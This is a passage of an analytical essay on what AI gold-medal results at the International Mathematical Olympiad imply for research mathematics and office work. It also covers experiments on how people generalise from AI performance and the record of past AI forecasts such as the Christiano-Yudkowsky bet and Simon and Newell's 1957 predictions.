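These results support Burnham on problems 3, 4 and 5, where public models already earned most of the marks at least sometimes, but much less on problems 1 and 2. None of the six models averaged more than 0.3 marks on problem 2, so the gold-level models improved on it greatly, even if Burnham is right that it takes more persistence than insight.

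The table also shows a weakness in the argument from ratings. Chen's scale measures difficulty for people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got five times as many marks on the problem rated 25 as on the one rated 5. Solving a problem rated 30 therefore does not show that a system can solve every problem rated lower. Burnham had warned before the contest, writing for Epoch AI, that people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons, and he inspected the individual problems partly to allow for this. But the statistical half of his case still uses difficulty for people as a measure of difficulty for AI systems.

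His own forecasts also suggest that he had something to learn. Before the contest he gave a 60 percent chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and only a 5 percent chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Two models then solved problem 3. It was unusually easy for a third problem, which explains most of that error, but he had thought three solved problems only somewhat likely, so seeing five solved should have changed his mind at least a little.

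### Problem 1 and the missing picture

Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but none of the public models reliably solved it. It concerns the points (a, b) for which a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. Contestants have to cover them all with n different lines and find how many of those lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

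The solution has three steps:

1. The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its edge. A line that does not run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points. When n is 4 or more, 3n − 3 is greater than 2n, so at least one of the lines must run along a side.
2. That line is not sunny. Deleting it, along with the points on it, leaves a triangle with n − 1 points along each side, covered by n − 1 lines. The number of sunny lines has not changed.
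3. A contestant can repeat this until only three lines and six points remain. Trying the possibilities there shows that 0, 1 or 3 of the lines can be sunny, but not 2. Putting the deleted sides back shows that the same numbers are possible for every larger n.

People can see step 2 by covering one side of the triangle with a finger, which leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. Chen's solution deals with this step in one sentence. According to Burnham, Google's model needed paragraphs of algebra for it, and OpenAI's proof was logically similar.

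The algebra is routine but long. If the deleted side is the line x = 1, for example, a proof can subtract 1 from every remaining x-coordinate, then check that each point's coordinates are still positive and now add up to at most n, and that every line keeps its direction. The other two sides need their own checks.

Burnham thinks the models could not picture the triangle, and guesses that the extra reasoning time let them find a way around this. Their proof was complete and earned the full 7 marks. But people can ordinarily picture shapes, and a contestant who wrote the same proof would almost certainly have been able to see the smaller triangle. Since both would get the same mark, finding out whether a system has this ordinary ability requires looking at how it solved the problem.

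### Reliability

Burnham credited the gold-level models with one real improvement, in reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs had to be free of gaps. If a model writes a correct proof 80 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will solve all five problems only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). To have an even chance of solving all five, it needs to succeed about 87 percent of the time on each problem. The public models were far below that rate, even after choosing from 32 attempts.

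OpenAI's model was also better at detecting its own failures. After a great deal of computation on problem 6, it gave no answer instead of a made-up proof. Brown told the interviewer that a Stanford mathematics professor had been sending him the same hard problem with each new reasoning model. Earlier models gave wrong answers, but this one recognised that it could not solve the problem. This is a single anecdote, but an employer would value the same habit in office work, where a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

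### What the score showed about mathematics

The score showed that language models could reliably write proofs for easy and medium olympiad problems. Burnham was right that it showed little about harder ones. He also wrote that the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress, so his argument gave no reason to expect slow progress.

A year later, AI systems achieved perfect scores. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, solved all six problems of the July 2026 contest. It was the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei's system also earned a perfect 42, which the IMO's president confirmed, according to 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched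 that score.

More general models seem to have done equally well. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the problems to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and to one from the mathematics start-up Axiom Math. All four scored 42. The marking was unofficial, but the scores are consistent with the official results.

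Gold-medal performance had also become very cheap. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool company Cline, describes a run in which the downloadable model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 on the 2026 paper with 12 cents' worth of computation. The gold cut-off was 29, six points lower than in 2025, so human contestants probably found the 2026 paper harder.

AI progressed just as fast in research mathematics, which several well-informed people had not expected. In the 2025 interview, Wei described a "very intimidating gap" between contest problems and a real research breakthrough. He reasoned that AI had gone from school problems that take a person a couple of seconds to olympiad problems that take an hour and a half, but a research result can take 1,500 hours. Daniel Litt made a similar point about how long research takes.

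Wei's figures could have supported a bolder forecast. An hour and a half is about 2,700 times as long as two seconds, and by his account AI had made most of that increase in about two years. The remaining step to 1,500 hours looked intimidating, but it was a factor of 1,000, proportionally smaller than the step AI had just taken. Nothing guaranteed that the pace would continue, but the size of the remaining step was a weak reason to expect otherwise.

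Another sceptic, Marcus, went further in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* He dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Schmidt may have been slightly early. Husain (2026) reports in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that in June 2026 leading models still fell short of top mathematicians on First Proof, a test of research-level proofs.

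But by then the fantasy was close to coming true. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 reached about 88 percent within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. An OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Mythos had also each solved a long-standing problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

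At the end of July 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said that the main result on each had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 at an existing model's prices, but that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. This does not diminish the ten solutions, but it leaves the success rate unknown.

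The people who expected the olympiad result to lead to progress in research were therefore closer to the truth than those who stressed how different research is. They were extrapolating from one kind of proof to another, so they did not need to assume a general factor. Their success is no evidence that olympiad results also predict how well a model handles invoices.

### What it showed about reasoning that is hard to check

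OpenAI thought the more important result was progress on hard-to-check tasks. Brown compared the olympiad with the AIME, a US contest whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program can mark these answers instantly, but an expert may need hours to mark a proof several pages long. If reinforcement learning works without instant marking, developers can use it on many more tasks.

Some critics objected that proofs are not really hard to check. Marking one takes time, but mathematicians know exactly what makes a proof valid and nearly always agree eventually. OpenAI's three markers, for example, reached a unanimous verdict on every proof. Three managers would be much less likely to agree on how best to reply to an angry customer or reorganise a department, and might not find out for months who was right.

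Burnham's view lies between the two. He described proofs in ordinary language as a "sweet spot", because no program can check them but people have well-developed standards for judging them. He thought success there was relevant to any other field in which people can recognize good work. This seems the most reasonable reading of the 2025 result. A model that learned to meet one set of unwritten standards might learn others, especially where experts agree, but the olympiad did not test any others.

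The mathematical results of 2026 add less to this question than to the previous one. OpenAI published its ten solutions with Lean versions that a computer can check. The perfect olympiad scores confirm that models can write reliable proofs in ordinary language, but proofs were the one hard-to-check task on which they had already succeeded. The transfer experiments provide more direct evidence. Reinforcement learning on everyday chat requests improved a model's replies, although a second AI model scored them.

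### What it showed about ordinary work

Neither company tested its gold-level model on office work, so drawing a conclusion about office work from the score required assuming that a model good at one kind of task is also good at others. The OpenAI team's remarks give two reasons to doubt that assumption.

Burnham describes the style of OpenAI's proofs as oddly telegraphic, like rough notes, and Wei called it "a little atrocious". A person who can prove these results can nearly always explain them in full sentences too. OpenAI had not trained this model much for readability, and the team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs before deciding to publish the originals. The developers knew how to train a model to write readably, but that skill did not come automatically with the mathematics. DeepMind's model did write clearly, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the IMO's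 markers found most of its proofs easy to follow.

The other was the team's answer to a question about the International Physics Olympiad. Wei expected the model to do well on the written part but not on the experimental part. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said, "We need to solve robotics first." Human medallists don't have this problem, since even a clumsy one can pick up the laboratory equipment.

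The 2026 contest showed even more clearly that a score does not show how broad a system's abilities are. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, reports that Huawei built its entry specifically for competitions. The system translated problems into formal statements and could use outside tools for algebra and drawing diagrams. It scored the same 42 points as the general-purpose models in Das's test, but there is no reason to think it could do the same range of other work.

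Since 2025, models have improved much less evenly at office work than at olympiad problems. By late 2026, leading models had perfect olympiad scores and had solved long-open problems, but they still fell short of an employee's standard when Epoch AI tested them on its own work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports a similar contrast for reading professional charts, such as survival curves and contour maps. GPT-6 Astra scored 71 percent, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 71.6 percent. Many adults could not read these charts either, so the scores do not show that the models are worse at this than an ordinary person. But anyone who judged the models' other skills by their mathematics would have expected far fewer mistakes.

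Since July 2025, AI has improved more slowly at office work than at mathematics, though OpenAI's new methods may well have contributed to progress in office work. A model can now win an olympiad gold medal for 12 cents, while employers still pay people to do most office work. An observer in July 2025 could have defended the broad inference by saying that OpenAI's methods would soon spread to everything else, but then AI should have improved about as fast at office work as at mathematics.

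## How people generalise from what they see an AI do

Several experiments have tested whether people judge AI systems by what humans find difficult. Participants usually see a system succeed or fail at one task and then predict how it will do at another. Most of the results suggest that people do judge AI this way, at least within a single subject area, but the effect on their decisions is smaller and less certain.

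### Predicting answers to school mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict an AI's performance, and found them in 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults in an online sample who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent of the problems correctly in August 2023, and it failed about as often on the easiest problems as on the hardest.

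They then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and asked another 222 the same about a randomly chosen person. Participants also answered the problems themselves, so they could tell which were hard. Nobody in the ChatGPT group was told anything about human scores.

For each extra percentage point of difficulty, participants' confidence fell by 0.65 points for the person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90 percent on the easiest problems to 65 percent on the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

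Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the smaller figure for ChatGPT to people expecting machines to be good at mathematics. It need not mean that people only half apply the human standard to AI. Among participants judging a person, the most optimistic tenth lowered their estimates by 0.35 points per point of difficulty, almost the same as the ChatGPT group.

Participants also estimated the chance of success on one hard problem, saw the result on a different problem, and revised their estimate. A success by ChatGPT raised their confidence by about 13 points more when the problem was one of the hardest than when it was one of the easiest. A failure lowered their confidence by about 5 points more when the problem was easy than when it was hard. The larger increase after success on a hard problem may be partly reasonable, since that success is fairly direct evidence about another hard problem.

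### Why a single estimate of ability leads to all-or-nothing use

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a person's idea of how difficult a task is for an AI is a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the person relies entirely on how hard tasks are for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person will never settle on using AI for only one of two tasks, even when that would work best.

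The success rates in one of their experiments show why. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Suppose a manager instead uses the simplest item response formula, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, and sets human ability at 0. The human success rates then imply difficulties of −1.27 for the easy problems and 1.21 for the hard ones. The manager could try three policies:

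- **AI on hard problems only.** A success rate of 66 percent implies an ability of 1.87. An AI with that ability would solve 96 percent of the easy problems, so the manager gives it those as well.
- **AI on easy problems only.** Here 66 percent implies an ability of −0.60 and a success rate of only 14 percent on hard problems. The manager stops using the AI.
- **AI on both, in equal numbers.** The ability that best fits the results is 0.90, which implies 90 percent on easy problems and 42 percent on hard ones. Both figures beat the human rates, so the manager keeps the AI on everything, although people would do better on the easy problems.

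Never using AI is also stable, because the manager then sees no results that could correct a low opinion of it.

With this formula, the manager keeps using the AI for everything if its two success rates add up to more than the human total of 101 percent, and otherwise drops it. An early system that solves 40 percent of easy problems and 50 percent of hard ones totals only 90 percent, so the manager rejects it even though it solves hard problems at twice the human rate. A later system that solves 66 percent of both gets all the work. Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this result, in which adoption comes too late and then goes too far. The forecaster in the invented timetable made the same two errors in the same order, expecting the feat too late and then office work too soon.

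### Delegating to "Morgan" or to a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this prediction by having participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and showing them each result. Participants then chose whether the person or the AI would solve ten more problems of each type. One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo that typed out its example answers. The other group worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to humans.

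| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both types | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

The groups had only 59 and 58 members, so the gap in over-adoption amounts to about 11 people. The true gap could plausibly be from 4 to 35 percentage points. An earlier sample of 309 people also over-adopted the black box less often, but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample.

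Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants divided the work correctly. The proof assumes someone who relies only on how hard tasks are for humans, but most participants evidently learned something from 60 results.

### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

A miscount of the letters in "strawberry" looks damning partly because no competent adult would make it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this kind of reaction with a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers and two useless ones. For half the parents, the useless answers were understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger ones, such as a comparison of baby-food brands. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

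The strange mistakes reduced confidence in the chatbot 80 percent more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39 percent of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Few people in either group then used the chatbot, about 6 in the first and 15 in the second.

The chatbot matched each question to a prewritten answer that people had checked, so a bizarre match was little evidence about the quality of its other answers. Users found most of those answers very useful.

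### Generalising from one subject to another

Someone who infers from an AI's success at a mathematics olympiad that it can do office work is generalising across subjects. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate.

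For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimates. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and concentrated the survey on those. By BERT's estimates, a wrong answer changes people's beliefs about another question 46 percent of the time, and a right answer does so 32 percent of the time. A wrong answer in chemistry makes people less confident about a question on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy barely changes their confidence about arithmetic.

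These results are consistent with people assuming a single scale of ability within related subjects, but not across all subjects. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people regard ability in mathematics as closer to ability in physics than to ability in literature. If so, many people may not judge how well an AI handles invoices from how well it does mathematics. However, one exam question is much weaker evidence than an olympiad medal, and Vafa and colleagues did not test how people generalise from anything so impressive.

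They also argue that a more capable model can be worse in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users quickly learn to give A only arithmetic. After seeing B do multivariable calculus, they trust it with all of mathematics, so they get more wrong answers from B than from A.

Vafa and colleagues tested this by scoring eight real models on how well people's confidence matched the models' answers. For users willing to rely on an answer that is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. For users who need to be 99 percent sure, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379.

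The reversal is weak evidence. At the 99 percent level, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly reflects how much people doubt the wrong answers. The scores imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60 percent chance of answering correctly on questions the models failed. The gap between the models is only a point or two, and it is based on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions.

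In one case, participants who saw the model Llama 2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong.

### Expecting an AI's abilities to be more alike than a person's

People may even expect an AI's abilities to correlate more strongly than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores.

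Participants who never saw the true scores expected another person to get 0.8 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and an AI to get 3.0 more. Those who saw the scores still thought the AI's results were much more closely correlated across topics than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. For example, when a weak AI did worse than expected in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, which they had already underestimated.

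Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. The bias was only partial, because a model with a separate ability for each topic fit participants' estimates better than a model with a single ability. Participants noticed that the AI had strengths and weaknesses but underestimated how large they were.

Kelly and colleagues chose language models separately for each topic so that the scores would match those of real people. The "AI" in the experiment could therefore combine several models, with a profile designed to resemble a person's. Participants had some reason to expect closer correlations from real models, since benchmark scores do tend to correlate more strongly across models than test scores do across people. They made a clearer mistake when they kept expecting them after many rounds of contrary results.

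### An experiment in which easy mistakes mattered little

If people judge AI by human difficulty, mistakes on easy tasks should put them off more than mistakes on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched ten attempts, in which the tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each correct diagram.

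More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But the average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The experiment does not rule out a real gap of two or three cents, which is about the effect of two extra errors.

Two other results point towards the expected effect. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them more than errors on complex diagrams did (p = 0.036 on a one-sided test, which would be about 0.07 on a two-sided one). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues found this second result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating.

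People may care about whether they can predict a tool as well as whether it resembles a person. They rely on a calculator, which is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In this experiment, the errors followed a simple pattern in both groups. A participant who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, so the average bid would stay about the same.

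Anthis's results may differ from those of the other studies because participants saw ten results with an obvious pattern, which was a better guide than human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants revised their beliefs after a single result, when human difficulty was nearly all they had to go on. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this reliance on human difficulty an error, and they note that it may be a sensible starting point for someone who knows little about a system, because learning about each task separately takes longer.

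### From online experiments to forecasts

Most of these studies used AI systems that are now old. A model that can win an olympiad medal would probably solve nearly all of the 414 school problems, so repeating that experiment today would require different tasks. The findings about people may last longer, but experience with AI could change them too, as the result for people who rarely follow AI hints suggests.

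People still find it hard to predict what newer AI systems can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants who tried the AI agents Operator and Manus learned the agents' abilities by trial and error, and their understanding of the agents remained incomplete and specific to the task. This is closer to the narrow generalisation that Vafa and colleagues found than to a belief in one general ability.

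Most participants in these experiments were also lay people, but professionals can misjudge AI too. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. It is unclear from this finding whether the consultants were judging the tasks by how hard they are for humans or could not tell them apart.

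Two surveys on biological risks come closer to forecasting. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters considered what would follow if AI passed certain tests. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Respondents expected such capabilities around 2030. However, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on that test within months.

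The other survey asked forecasters how well people would do in a randomised trial of laboratory tasks, which some attempted with language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the people with language models to succeed at three core tasks, but only 5 percent did. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, came closer than the biosecurity and virology experts.

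The survey respondents expected AI to reach the test result later than it did and to give practical help sooner than it did, as someone who assumed AI had a human-like general ability would. But other explanations fit equally well. The respondents may have underestimated the pace of AI progress and overestimated how well beginners can follow written advice in a laboratory. They also overestimated the success rate of the internet-only group, predicting 12 percent when the true figure was 7 percent, an error unrelated to AI.

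The experiments therefore make it plausible that how hard tasks are for humans distorts forecasts of AI, but they do not measure by how much. Participants judged what an existing system could do. A forecaster also has to estimate how fast developers will improve it, and can get that wrong without being wrong about general ability. A direct test would be to tell some forecasters about a new AI feat in mathematics, not tell others, and ask both groups when AI will be able to do a particular office job. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

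## What forecasters expected before and after impressive results

Forecasters have published enough dated predictions about AI that we can look for both errors outside the laboratory. Wrong predictions are easy to spot, but it is harder to tell whether an assumed general factor caused the mistake, because few forecasters wrote down how they arrived at their numbers.

Someone who believes that any machine that can perform a certain feat must also have general ability can't consistently think the feat more likely than general ability by the same date. If they give general AI a 5 percent chance by 2030, they can give the feat at most 5 percent. A forecaster who gives the feat a higher chance thinks a machine might manage it without general ability, so they don't hold that belief in its strict form.

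### Champion chess and general intelligence

The clearest example of the reverse form is in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He speculated that any chess programs able to beat everyone would be "programs of general intelligence", and that they might refuse a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. The computer scientist Ernest Davis already considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved when he wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* between the two matches. Deep Blue chose extraordinarily good moves, but it couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

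Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won the first match by stepping back from the game and finding the program's weaknesses, which Deep Blue could not do. The rematch showed that a program could win without this ability. Davis had allowed for that possibility and still thought the ability made people far more adaptable.

Hofstadter gave no date, so his mistake was about what champion chess requires. Anyone who accepted his view and thought general intelligence was far off would also have expected a long wait for a champion chess program. But Davis recalled, with a warning about hindsight, that Hofstadter's prediction had seemed far-fetched to him in 1979.

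### The bet on an olympiad gold medal

In November 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for an event on which their views of AI progress led to different predictions. They chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of this happening between 2022 and 2025 at less than 8 percent and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 16 percent. After the 2025 results, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

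Christiano's estimate was low, but he had not assumed that machines have a human-like range of abilities. A commenter asked whether a system that could solve the hardest problem wouldn't also be able to solve the others. Christiano replied that people who solve the hardest problems also tend to win gold medals, "but unfortunately for machines it looks quite noisy". A machine might win gold in a lucky year, because two of the six problems are often nearly mechanical, many geometry problems can be solved by calculation, and four solved problems are sometimes enough. He gave a machine a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem, and he therefore thought a gold medal was about twice as likely as that.

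His definition of the hardest problem also allowed for the difference between people and machines. It was usually problem 6, but he would use problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Slightly fewer contestants solved problem 6 than problem 3, so judged by human results, AlphaProof had solved that year's hardest problem. By Christiano's definition, no AI solved the hardest problem before the bet ended.

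In the discussion that led to the bet, Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive economic impact. So he did not believe that winning an olympiad medal requires general competence.

He did think the two were connected, and he announced in advance how strongly. A gold medal would raise his probability of powerful AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent. By powerful AI he meant transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Bayes' rule shows what this update implies:

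- A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and 40 percent is odds of 2 to 3. The medal would therefore double the odds.
- A medal by 2025 must then be twice as likely if powerful AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. With an overall chance of 8 percent, that means 12.8 percent in the first case and 6.4 percent in the second.
- If no AI won a medal, his estimate for powerful AI would fall only slightly, from 25 to about 24 percent.

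Someone who thought that any olympiad medallist, human or machine, must be generally competent would have moved much closer to 100 percent. Christiano also said that a silver or bronze medal would not change his mind.

Other people in the same discussion were more optimistic. A former IMO silver medallist, who had also served on the jury of another olympiad, went through the types of problem that a program could solve by brute calculation. The commenter estimated that such a program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the last problem. The 2025 language models also scored 35 and missed only the last problem, but without the specialised solvers the commenter had in mind.

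Expectations rose after AI systems did well in the contest itself. According to a comment on the online post *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, the prediction-market probability of a gold medal by 2025 was 69 percent after the silver-standard result of July 2024. Forecasters could make that update without assuming a general ability factor, because they were extrapolating from one score to a slightly higher one in the same contest.

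### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

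| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups found the olympiad result the most surprising, but they also underestimated progress on exam questions and reading. Those tests cover a much wider range of knowledge than an olympiad, so the participants seem to have underestimated AI progress in general.

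Their other forecasts count against the strict rule. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the same groups' median dates for "advanced AI" were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn a hard video game.

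The AI experts gave a machine an 8.6 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, but gave advanced AI only a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, less than half their probability for the medal. Both groups evidently thought a machine might win a medal without being generally intelligent.

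This check is rough because the figures are for groups, so some individuals may have held the rule, and because only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI. Bostrom might also wait before affirming anything. But the numbers are hard to explain if most participants believed that olympiad mathematics requires general ability.

They might still have assumed a looser connection. The superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the experts did and also thought the medal less likely. People who judged both from one impression of how good AI was would show this pattern, but so would people who were generally cautious about predicting dramatic change. According to Hadshar, one argument participants gave for later dates was that "Generalization is hard", which is nearly the opposite of assuming that one ability brings the rest.

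### Olympiad medals and dishwashing robots

A bet offered in April 2022 shows more clearly how two forecasters connected different tasks. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included an IMO gold medal, high scores on three benchmarks, a very expensive training run, a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

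In the comments, one of the two wrote that all these tasks would be very easy for AI developers who were only a few steps from AGI. The same person would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or do well on mathematical word problems. This reasoning treats different abilities as signs of one general level, so failing at dishwashing suggests that AGI is far away.

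Another commenter replied that driving and handling objects need very good models of the physical world, which seem to have little to do with symbolic reasoning. A system might do advanced software engineering long before it could load a dishwasher. AI progress since then has mostly matched this view.

Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, well before any AI reached gold-medal standard. Barnett later wrote that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen how poor the predictions were, because the trend on MMLU already pointed to scores above 90 percent within a few years. By this account, the main error was ignoring the available trends. Soon after offering the bet, Barnett had also written that there was a "huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will gain all abilities together.

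### From theorem proofs to management in 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known forecast that AI would become broadly capable, based on its early feats. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of an address that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 to operations researchers, who used mathematics to improve business decisions, mostly for factory managers and production-scheduling clerks.

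Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the argument at length. Simon and Newell observed that most executive decisions, such as how to word a sick-leave policy or judge a public relations department, have no clear numerical goal and no known method of solution. They described programs that had begun to solve less structured problems like these. Their own program found proofs of mathematical theorems. Others played checkers fairly well, designed small electric motors and composed music.

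Simon and Newell concluded that computers could now think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is very close to inferring from an AI's olympiad results that it can do office work. They believed that they had the beginnings of a theory of how people solve problems by rules of thumb, and that computers could simulate this process. If the program found proofs the way people do, they could reasonably expect the same method to work on other problems.

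In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that computers would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but they gave no date. They also made four ten-year predictions, including that a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted. In 2020, Timothy Taylor wrote on his blog, Conversable Economist, that machines were still a considerable distance from matching that range.

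The missed chess date is weak evidence about a general factor, since Simon and Newell were extrapolating from weak chess to strong chess. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who had seen the articles on their chess program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". The address also set a ten-year deadline for particular feats but none for general ability, so it did not treat the two as arriving together. The programs' success at a few tasks made Simon and Newell too optimistic about almost everything.

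Simon did not accept that the predictions had failed. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

### AI agents in 2025

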